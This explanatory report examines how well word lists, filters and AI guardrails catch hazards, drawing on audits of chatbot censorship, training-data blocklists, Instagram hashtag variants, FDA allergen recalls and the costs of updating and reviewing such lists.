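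Results also vary between allergens. *KERL* (2025), which presents a recipe recommender built on a language model, reports an F measure of 0.952 for nut-free recipes. Dairy-free recipes were harder. Of the models tested, only the new system and Llama-2 recommended correct ones. The researchers attribute their system's lower score on dairy-free recipes to a shortage of such examples in its training data.

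People with skin allergies have to avoid certain ingredients in products such as creams and shampoos. *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling* reports that, in a test, GPT-4 recommended some products with cross-reactive ingredients, which are different substances that can set off the same allergy. A list that names only the original allergen would miss these ingredients too. The researchers advise patients to check the chatbot's suggestions against established allergen databases and current product labels.

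## Audits of text filters and blocklists in use

People who use a chatbot or a social network rarely know which words its filter blocks. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their training data. Recent reports tended to describe filters only in general terms, and the survey lists ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports did not mention a strategy for filtering out harmful text.

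When a filter's list is secret, outside researchers have to study the filter through its decisions. Suppose a recipe website has a secret list of milk terms and blocks 30 of the 100 recipes a tester submits. By reading those 30, the tester can work out the filter's precision. To work out its recall, the tester must also read the other 70 to find the milk recipes that got through. The results apply only to the recipes submitted. If none of them mentions kefir, the tester can't tell whether "kefir" is on the list. And if a blocked recipe contains both whey and butter, the tester doesn't know which word triggered the block, or whether the site uses a classifier instead of a list.

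Misses are even harder to find on a live service. If a harmful text gets past the filter and nobody notices, there may be no record of the error.

### Blocked questions and blocked answers

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues audited five Chinese chatbots in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. Chinese law requires such services to keep certain political content out of their answers. The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 queries. From March 9 to 16, 2025, they put each query to each chatbot five times, always in a new conversation.

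A service can block a question before the model answers it (input blocking) or stop the answer while the model is writing it (output blocking). Either can look like a refusal by the model on the screen. The researchers therefore recorded the data passing between their browser and each service, which showed where the process stopped. Three of the services also blocked some queries after searching the web but before answering.

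| Chatbot | Company | Queries blocked at least once | Share of 240 | Output blocks as a share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 | 78% | 79% |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 | 49% | 53% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | 37% | 62% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | 26% | 26% |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | 6% | 11% |

Because the experts chose questions likely to cause a block, these rates would be much lower in ordinary conversations. They also can't show which company's filter is the most complete, because there is no public record of what each company meant to block. Doubao might have a short list, or ByteDance might have trained the model to avoid sensitive subjects, leaving the filter less to block.

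If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input in one run, it did so in all five. Qwen, for example, blocked 33 questions a total of 165 times. Baidu-Chat blocked a question at the input only once, but it stopped ten others just before the search results arrived, in 38 of their 50 runs.

Output blocking was much less consistent. Ablove and colleagues count 349 queries with at least one blocked answer, but only 29 of these (8%) had their answers blocked in all five runs. The 349 must count some queries more than once, for different chatbots, because there were only 240 queries in total. The figures for the individual chatbots add up to 32 instead of 29, but this hardly changes the result.

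Even a filter that never changes would produce this difference. The question is the same in every run, but the model words its answer differently each time and may include something that triggers the filter in only some runs. Some answers can hardly avoid a trigger. DeepSeek blocked its answers to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five runs in each language, since a correct answer names Xi Jinping. A word list would block the same questions consistently, but so would a classifier with a fixed threshold.

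Anyone who tests an output filter therefore needs to repeat each question. DeepSeek blocked answers to 70 queries a total of 143 times, or about 29 times per run, so a single run would have found only about 29 of the 70. (The paper's text gives these figures for input blocking, but its percentages show that they belong to output blocking.)

Coverage also depended on the language. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions at the input in both forms of Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered them in Chinese. Such gaps could arise if a company compiles a separate list for each language, but the audit couldn't confirm this. All five companies have changed their services since January 2025, so the results describe only the filters of early 2025.

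### Four filters and three guardrails on the same sentences

Researchers can learn more when they can run all the filters on the same text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) did this in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* with four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are models that label a chatbot's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. The text came from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

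Two of the filters are word lists. The Hatebase list contains mainly racist and misogynist terms, and the Shutterstock list contains mainly sexual ones. The other two, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, are trained models. The guardrails are Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which researchers developed alongside a safety benchmark.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

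Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two filters that each flag a random 10% of sentences will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both let most sentences through. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0 in this case and 1 for perfect agreement. If the two filters agreed on 91% of sentences instead, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

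| Systems compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
| Shutterstock list and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 |
| Shutterstock list and MD-Judge | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |
| Shutterstock list and Llama Guard | 0.25 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each agreed more closely with a simple list of sexual words than with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with all the guardrails. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. For example, Llama Guard's categories follow Meta's usage policy and include intellectual property and privacy.

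Stranisci and colleagues ran the guardrails on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged and on 257,210 sentences from the same documents that no filter had flagged. (These numbers add up to more than the paper's combined total of 308,308, so there is an error or an unexplained overlap.) Each guardrail labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 (1.5% to 4.2%) of the unflagged sentences unsafe.

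| Guardrail | Most common reasons for an "unsafe" label on unflagged sentences |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Intellectual property (34.7%), privacy (33.9%), indiscriminate weapons (6.7%) |
| MD-Judge | Representation and toxicity (75.1%), socioeconomic harms (11.8%), information and safety (9.9%) |
| Qwen3Guard | Crimes without violence (24.0%), sensitive political subjects (22.8%), sexual material (19.7%) |

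Most of Llama Guard's labels are for copyright or privacy problems, which the word lists weren't designed to find, so these labels aren't evidence of gaps in the lists. The same is true of the sentences it labelled as about weapons, which must number between about 260 and 720. MD-Judge's results are more relevant because it put 2,948 sentences in the category of representation and toxicity, which three of the four filters are supposed to cover.

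### Why a guardrail's verdict is not ground truth

Those 2,948 sentences are only possible misses. If all 257,210 unflagged sentences were harmless and a guardrail wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would label 5,144 sentences unsafe. That is within the range the researchers observed, so we can't conclude from the totals alone that the filters missed anything harmful.

The guardrails also classified single sentences without their context, as though a user had typed them into a chatbot. One sentence explained how doctors scrape a little skin from a wart to examine it. Llama Guard and MD-Judge classified it as safe, while Qwen3Guard labeled it "controversial" and assigned it to the category of unethical acts. The researchers counted "controversial" as unsafe in their main analysis, which raised Qwen3Guard's unsafe total.

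Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. False alarms are probably less common in the full collection, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, so they may have kept some that they considered harmful. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46, so human verdicts also vary from person to person.

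People could estimate the number of misses by reading a random sample of the unflagged sentences. If they read 1,000 and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of the unflagged sentences were harmful. In this collection, that could still mean up to about 770 misses.

### One word list and 30 million documents

The Shutterstock list was meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The developers of C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, later used it to remove every document that contained any word on the list. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what this removed in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

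| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. A single match deleted the whole document, so longer documents were more likely to be removed.

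In a random sample of 100,000 documents removed by the blocklist, only 31% belonged to groups with largely sexual content. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Some of the remaining 69% may still have been offensive, since the list also contains slurs, but their subjects suggest that many were harmless.

Dodge and colleagues also used a model to estimate the dialect of each document. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model had learned these dialects from tweets, so it may have misclassified many web pages. It may also have treated some informal or offensive words as signs of a particular dialect, which would exaggerate the difference.

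The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned any other kind of identity. In a sample of 50 removed documents, the researchers found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these discussed same-sex marriage. Most of the sampled documents were therefore ones the list was meant to remove, but it also removed many that a reader would have kept. The researchers advised against using blocklists to build collections of web text.

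### Which groups lose the most text

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how seven filters affect mentions of real people. They took five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 128,000 mentions of people listed in Wikidata, an online database. They divided these people by gender and into "Western" and "post-colonial" groups, counting African Americans and similar minorities as post-colonial. The table shows the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

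| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check (classifier) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia (classifier) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of Western men. But it removed few mentions of anyone, so the overall effect was small. Women's share of all mentions fell from 21.5% to 21.2%.

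Some of the removals were intended. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, though it was not among the most common before filtering. Other matches were more clearly mistakes. The five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list included "married to", a phrase that appears in many harmless biographies, and those for the Shutterstock list included "dick", which is also a nickname for Richard.

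The Wikipedia filter, which is meant to select well-written documents, removed a larger share of men than of women. It also kept more than 90% of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged, so it was not a good filter for harm even though it removed more text.

The later audit by Stranisci and colleagues found larger differences between groups.

| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Mentions of men flagged | Mentions of women flagged |
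|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

It is unclear which sentences these rates describe. According to the paper, they cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they are far higher than they would be for ordinary web text. But the four filters' rates would then add up to at least 100% for each group, and for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%.

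A high flag rate also doesn't prove over-blocking. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%. Nearly all of them must have contained a word from the list, which suggests that many came from sexual web pages. The filters might have flagged those pages correctly, or they might have deleted harmless ones as well. To find out, people would have to judge a sample of the flagged sentences for each group.

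### New spellings after a ban on Instagram

Users of social networks often have reason to think about a filter, unlike most of the people who wrote these web pages. In 2012 Instagram restricted hashtags (searchable labels on posts) that promoted eating disorders. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied about 2.4 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014 that contained one of 17 restricted hashtags or a variant spelling.

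The researchers identified 672 variants, about 40 for each original hashtag. In the collection, 51% of posts contained a variant and none of the 17 originals, so an exact-word list of the originals would have missed about half of the posts. It would also have missed any posts on the subject that had neither an original hashtag nor a known variant.

The average share of posts with a variant was 13.1 percentage points higher after the restrictions than before. The spellings also moved further from the originals. Stewart and colleagues measured this by edit distance, the smallest number of letters added, removed or replaced to turn one word into another. "Yoghurt" has an edit distance of 1 from "yogurt", and "yoghourt" has 2.

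| Edit distance from the original | Number of variants | Share of posts with such a variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

Variants at distances of 3 and 4 grew the most over time. A similarity rule that allowed one changed letter would have caught the most common variants, but it would have become less effective as the more distant ones spread.

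Newcomers caused much of the growth. People used fewer variants the longer they stayed, but each new group of users began with more variants, and more distant ones. Some of these newcomers may have been existing users who opened new accounts after Instagram banned their old ones.

### Whether the restrictions caused the change

The best evidence that Instagram's restrictions led to the new spellings is a comparison with Twitter, which did not restrict these hashtags. In a sample of 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014, 15.0% contained a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts. Twitter also showed no statistically significant change after April 2012, when Instagram's restrictions began. A general fashion for the new spellings should have spread on both platforms.

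The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two platforms had different users and the Twitter sample was small. The collection method may also have exaggerated the growth. The researchers gathered the Instagram posts in late 2014, when they could no longer search directly for many of the restricted hashtags, so posts with only an original hashtag may have been harder to find than posts with a variant.

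People also change their spelling for other reasons. Variants were fairly common on Twitter (15%) even without any restrictions. On Instagram, posts with more distant variants received slightly more likes, so users may have adopted them partly to fit in. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes users who alter words for fear that TikTok will remove or hide their posts, but notes that some may do it so that only certain people understand them.

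The restrictions probably caused much of the growth in variants, but that doesn't mean they increased the harm. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), a press release about an earlier study of the Instagram data, says in its headline that banning words "makes it worse". It reports that posts with variants mentioned self-harm and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider community. But people who were already more unwell may have been more likely to adopt the variants. To measure the effect on harm, researchers would also need to know how many people stopped posting or never found the posts.

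Counts of variants also miss users who stop labelling their posts, and a word list cannot catch a video that has no relevant text. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some users later avoided hashtags and other written clues altogether. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) reports that in-group references included images and sounds, and that their meanings changed quickly.

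Adding every new spelling to a blocklist can also block posts by people trying to recover from an eating disorder. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) found that explicit hashtags promoting eating disorders were still in use on Twitter, while some misspelled hashtags on TikTok led to videos about recovery. The people who posted those videos may have changed the spelling because they expected TikTok's filter to block their videos along with the posts it was meant to remove.

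## Recall records, update delays and the cost of upkeep

A list of hazard terms can't find an allergen the label doesn't mention. US food recalls give some idea of how often labels omit an allergen and how often they only use the wrong word for it.

### Causes of allergen recalls

In *Recalls Associated with Food Allergens and Gluten in FDA-Regulated Foods* (2023), Sharma, Ma and Luccioli of the FDA examined 1,471 recalls from October 2012 to September 2019. To avoid counting one mistake many times, they left out recalls that followed from an earlier one, as when several firms had bought the same contaminated spice. Major allergens caused 1,415 of the recalls, and milk, the most common, was involved in 531. The researchers could identify the cause of 1,286 recalls, and 914 of these (71%) were due to labelling errors.

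Most labelling errors did not involve unfamiliar names. The last column of the table gives the share of recalls in the FDA's most serious class, which covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

| Cause | Recalls | Share of known causes | Most serious class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong package or wrong label | 326 | 25% | 54% |
| Allergen in an ingredient not carried over to the label | 231 | 18% | 45% |
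| Wrong terminology | 121 | 9% | 19% |
| Label not updated, or computer error | 109 | 8% | 66% |
| Allergen not declared in English | 12 | 1% | 50% |
| Other labelling errors | 115 | 9% | 30% |
| Allergen got into the food by accident | 301 | 23% | 68% |
| Other | 71 | 6% | 49% |

In a terminology error, the label names the food but not with the word the law requires. In Food Safety Magazine, Steven Gendel, then the FDA's food allergen coordinator, and colleagues cite examples such as labels that say "butter" but not "milk", or "flour" but not "wheat". A shopper whose list of milk terms includes "butter" would catch the butter label, and one whose list includes French words would catch "lait" (milk).

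No list helps if a worker puts cookies with milk into the package for cookies without it, because the label describes a different product. A list is nearly as useless when a manufacturer buys a coating that contains milk and doesn't copy "milk" onto the final label, which can happen when the supplier has changed its recipe. In FoodNavigator-USA's *Quick fixes could quell rising tide of undeclared allergen food recalls* (2014), one consultant said the supplier's notice of the change may sit unopened in an email inbox.

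A perfect list of names could therefore have helped readers with the 133 or so of the 1,286 recalls (10%) that were due to terminology or a foreign language. It could also have helped with some of the 35 recalls in which the "Contains" statement was incomplete, because the full ingredient list sometimes named the missing allergen. Counting all 35 raises the share to 13%.

Even these figures may be too high, because terminology errors are probably more common among the mistakes people discover than among all mistakes. An inspector can spot "butter" without "milk" by reading the package, but finding an ingredient that the label omits may take a laboratory test or an allergic reaction.

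The low share of terminology recalls in the most serious class doesn't prove that unfamiliar names are harmless. Gendel and colleagues explain that the FDA often chooses a lower class when it is common knowledge that an ingredient contains the allergen, as with butter. The agency also treats wheat as less dangerous, and none of the 117 recalls for wheat alone was in the top class.

An earlier FDA analysis, which Gendel and colleagues summarize, covers recalls from September 2009 to September 2012. The most common cause was the wrong package or label, followed by wrong terminology and then by allergens not carried over from an ingredient. According to FoodNavigator-USA, the wrong package or label accounted for 82 of 281 recalls with a known cause (29%), so terminology accounted for at most 29%. By 2013–2019, carry-over errors had overtaken terminology errors. Sharma and colleagues added separate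 categories for foreign-language labels and incomplete "Contains" statements, which may have taken some cases out of the terminology group. But even with both categories added back, terminology would have 168 recalls and carry-over 231. Gendel and colleagues could not explain why firms made so many terminology errors or why the number was not falling.

In *Microbiological Hazards, Not Undeclared Allergens, Dominate United States Food Recalls*, Zhang, Wong and Schaneberg (2026) used 70 hand-built keyword rules to sort 24,761 FDA recall records from fiscal years 2013 to 2025 by type of hazard. Each record covers one product, so a single recall can account for dozens of records. In a manual check of 300 records, the rules had assigned the right category to 95.7%. No rule matched 1,899 of the 24,761 records (7.7%).

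The researchers checked whether this gap could overturn their main result, that microbes such as *Listeria* accounted for 1.7 times as many recalled products as allergens did. If all 1,899 unmatched records had been about allergens, microbes would still have led 11,443 to 8,616. The list was therefore good enough to compare totals despite its known gaps, although it could be inadequate for finding every recalled product with undeclared milk. The texts were also fairly easy to match, because recall notices are written to state what is wrong with the food.

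### A recipe bot and a medical search summary

In June 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE launched a chatbot that wrote recipes for leftovers. Users typed in at least three ingredients, and some typed things that weren't food. Political commentator Liam Hehir entered water and two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. Gizmodo's *Supermarket AI Offers Recipe for Mom’s Famous Mustard Gas* reports that the bot called the result "Aromatic Water Mix" and recommended it as a refreshing drink.

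A short list of terms could have caught this recipe, because Hehir had used the ordinary names of the cleaning products and the recipe included them as ingredients. But people also tried glue and cat food, and Next Nature's *AI supermarket bot suggests serving human flesh and chlorine gas* describes a stew with 500 grams of human meat. Few people listing kitchen hazards would have thought to include human meat.

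The supermarket responded by listing what users could enter instead of what they couldn't. According to Museum of Failure's *AI Meal Planner*, programmers replaced the free-text box with a fixed list of supermarket items, and Next Nature reports that users could then enter only edible ingredients. In a test for TRT World's *New Zealand supermarket AI meal planner app suggests poisonous recipes*, the bot rejected a combination of fabric conditioner, cookies and mint leaves with a message about "invalid ingredients".

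A list of permitted terms has gaps too, but they cause a different error. A hazard list that omits "kefir" lets a kefir recipe through, while a list of permitted foods that omits it blocks the recipe. The user may then complain, which alerts the operator to the gap. A permitted list suits a recipe bot, whose users need only a few thousand words, but it would not work for a general chatbot, whose users can ask about anything.

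Checking only what users type also misses anything the bot adds to the recipe. Gizmodo noticed that the bot sometimes added ingredients nobody had entered, such as bread or milk. Both are permitted foods, so only a check of the output against a list of allergens could have warned a user with a milk allergy.

PAK'nSAVE retired the bot in March 2025. PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023) gives a total of about 88,300 recipes but not the number that were hazardous, so we can't tell from the incident how often a list would have been needed.

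In a more recent case, the *Guardian* found that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above some search results, gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity. A person with serious liver disease might wrongly conclude that their results were healthy. No list of hazard terms could have detected the omission, because the summaries contained ordinary medical words and numbers. A list that flagged every mention of liver tests would have blocked good answers as well as bad ones.

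Google removed AI Overviews for particular searches, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that a search for "lft reference range" still produced one. LFT is a common abbreviation for "liver function test", so the correction did not cover an alias.

Google disputes that all the summaries were wrong. It told Gizmodo that its clinicians had found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026). An operator may therefore need specialists to judge whether an answer is hazardous before deciding which searches to block.

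### How long an update takes

A list's update delay is the time between when a hazard or name first appears and when it is added to the list. The first appearance often goes unrecorded, so official dates usually give only part of the delay, and even these partial delays vary greatly.

| List | Starting point | Decision | In effect | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US major allergens: sesame | Petition of November 18, 2014 | April 23, 2021 | January 1, 2023 | 8 years and 1 month |
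| Chemical Weapons Convention: first change to the schedules | Attack in 2018 | November 27, 2019 | June 7, 2020 | About 2 years |
| Google's summaries: reworded liver searches | News report of January 11, 2026 | Not announced | January 2026 | Hours |

When the *Citizen Petition* (2014) asked the FDA to treat sesame like a major allergen, the European Union, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already required labels to name it. In the United States, manufacturers could declare some forms of sesame as "spice" or "flavor", as Morgan Lewis' *Sesame Becomes Newest Major Food Allergen* (2021) explains. Adding "tahini", a sesame paste, to a list of terms to check for would not have helped a shopper find the sesame behind those labels.

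Almost four years after the petition, FDA asked the public for evidence on how many Americans are allergic to sesame, how often labels call it something else, and what a change would cost manufacturers (*Sesame as an Allergen in Foods*, 2018). CSPI, a consumer group that had supported the petition, counted 4,821 comments, most of them in favour (*Sesame Allergen Labeling Fact Sheet*, 2019).

Only Congress could change the statutory list, and in 2021 it made its first addition since creating the list in 2004. Manufacturers had 20 months before the requirement took effect. *The Food Allergy Safety, Treatment, Education, and Research Act of 2021*, a page on the US government's food safety website, notes that Congress also asked for recommendations on a timely, evidence-based way to change the definition of a major allergen. Lawmakers evidently saw the existing process as a problem.

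For the Chemical Weapons Convention, the table counts the two-year delay from an attack that used an unlisted nerve agent. Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that the Soviet Union had developed this type of agent before the treaty took effect in 1997, so the full delay was more than 22 years. The gap affected declarations and inspections but not the ban on using the agent as a weapon.

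Treaty politics determined how long the final stage took. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, supported two proposals to change the schedules. But on April 9, 2019, Russia objected to one and Burundi to the other (CBW Events, 2019), so the full conference of member states had to decide. It adopted both that November. The changes took effect a little over six months later, on June 7, 2020, according to a note from the organization that carries out the treaty (OPCW, 2019).

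A provider that screens DNA orders can add a sequence to its own database without a vote by a legislature or treaty conference. However, *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that database coverage differs between providers and that no binding global standard requires them to screen in the same way. One provider may therefore flag a sequence months before another.

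Getting suppliers to agree takes longer than changing one database. The consortium that wrote shared rules for disputed sequences got through about two proposals a month. Waiting for research can take even longer, since nobody can make a well-founded entry for a gene whose function is unknown.

Benchtop machines, which let laboratories make DNA themselves, could add another step to updates. A supplier can add a new entry to one central database for all its customers, but if each machine carries its own copy, the entry has to reach every machine.

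Online services can be much faster. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* describes checks made several hours after the *Guardian* reported that reworded searches still produced summaries. By then, none of them did. The checks can't show whether Google had blocked more phrases or changed something broader. But journalists had to find the problem first, and the flawed summaries may have been online for much longer. With PAK'nSAVE's bot, about two months passed between the launch and the news reports.

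The effect of a delay depends on how quickly new hazards appear. If they appear at a steady rate, then:

Entries missing at any time = new hazards per week × update delay in weeks

The UN's count of new psychoactive substances has recently grown by about three a week. A list kept two weeks behind would lack about six of them, and one kept six months behind would lack 78. If the delay were as long as the one for sesame, the list would lack more than 1,200. Many of the missing drugs would no longer matter, since such a drug typically stays on a national market for less than two years, but for the same reason most drugs would be added too late for their entries to be useful.

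The set of major allergens changes so rarely that even an eight-year delay in updating a list leaves few entries missing. The harm can still be large, because a missing entry may be a common food.

### The work of keeping a list current

Published figures for the money or staff time spent maintaining hazard lists are hard to find. In its 2018 notice, the FDA asked what sesame labelling would cost but gave no estimate, and that cost would fall on food manufacturers, not on whoever maintains the list. Maintainers have to find new names, check them, retire old entries and review false alarms.

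Firms discovered the problem in only 279 (23%) of the 1,204 allergen recalls whose origin Sharma and colleagues could establish. Of the rest, 408 began with government agencies, 392 with complaints and 125 with allergic reactions. A hazard list probably needs a similar way for users to report missing terms, because its compilers will not notice that a name is missing if they have never heard of it.

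Official records can also supply new entries, but with a delay. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA took a median of 38 days to classify a recalled product by severity, and more than 126 days for the slowest tenth. A compiler who waited for the classification before adding a product would typically be more than a month behind.

Checking a candidate name means finding out what else it can refer to and what it matches in ordinary text. The manual review by Zhang and colleagues gives an idea of the scale. If a person needed one minute per record, checking 300 would take five hours. Reading the 1,899 records that no rule had matched, which is where new terms are most likely to turn up, would take about 32 hours. (The one minute is an assumption.)

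Maintainers may need to remove an entry because its legal status has changed, as coconut's did when the FDA stopped counting it as a major allergen, or because the hazard has disappeared. An obsolete entry that matches almost nothing does little harm. Ambiguous words create more work for reviewers. In the earlier example, adding "quark" to a milk list caught two more recipes and 40 physics articles. If each review took three minutes, a reviewer would spend 126 minutes to find two recipes. That might be worthwhile for a cook with a severe allergy, but not for a website that sorts recipes by ingredient.

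The 109 food recalls caused by outdated labels or computer errors were more than three times as likely to be in the most serious class as those caused by wrong terminology. Gendel and colleagues describe workers who loaded an old version of a label file into the printer. A developer who updates a hazard list but leaves the previous version running on one server would make the same kind of mistake.

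### What it costs to review false alarms

The figures in this example are illustrative, not measurements from a real service. A chatbot produces 100,000 replies a day, of which 50 are hazardous. The list has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and a person spends three minutes on each flagged reply.

False alarms = 99,950 × 1% ≈ 1,000 a day

Hits = 50 × 80% = 40 a day

Review time = (1,000 + 40) × 3 minutes = 3,120 minutes, or 52 hours a day

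If a reviewer can read for 6.5 hours in a shift, the service needs eight reviewers every day, or about 11 employees working five days a week. At $30 an hour, the reading time alone costs about $570,000 a year. Reviewers spend 78 minutes reading for each hazardous reply the list catches, and the list still misses ten hazardous replies a day.

The false alarm rate has a very large effect on the cost.

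| False alarm rate | Replies to review per day | Review hours per day | Cost per year | Review time per hazardous reply found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 140 | 7 | $77,000 | 11 minutes |
| 1% | 1,040 | 52 | $570,000 | 78 minutes |
| 5% | 5,038 | 252 | $2.8 million | 6.3 hours |

Adding new names takes far less time than reviewing flagged replies. If three new substances appeared each week and an expert spent an hour on each, the work would take 156 hours a year. Reviewing flagged replies at the 1% rate would take 18,980 hours, more than 100 times as long. It would be worth using part of the hour spent on each substance to check for false alarms, because a new entry that wrongly flags 20 replies a day adds an hour of review every day.

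Exceptions can save some of this time. If one ambiguous word causes 100 false alarms a day, an exception that removes them saves five hours of review. The operator can also run a classifier on the flagged replies before reviewers read them. Suppose it clears 90% of the false alarms but also wrongly clears 5% of the hits. Reviewers would then have 138 replies to read instead of 1,040, which would take about seven hours a day. The screen would catch 38 hazardous replies instead of 40, and its recall would fall from 80% to 76%.

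An operator could avoid paying reviewers by blocking every flagged reply automatically. In this example, about 1,000 users a day would then lose a harmless answer. Their lost time would not appear in the operator's budget, and unless they complained, the operator might never learn which entries had blocked harmless answers.
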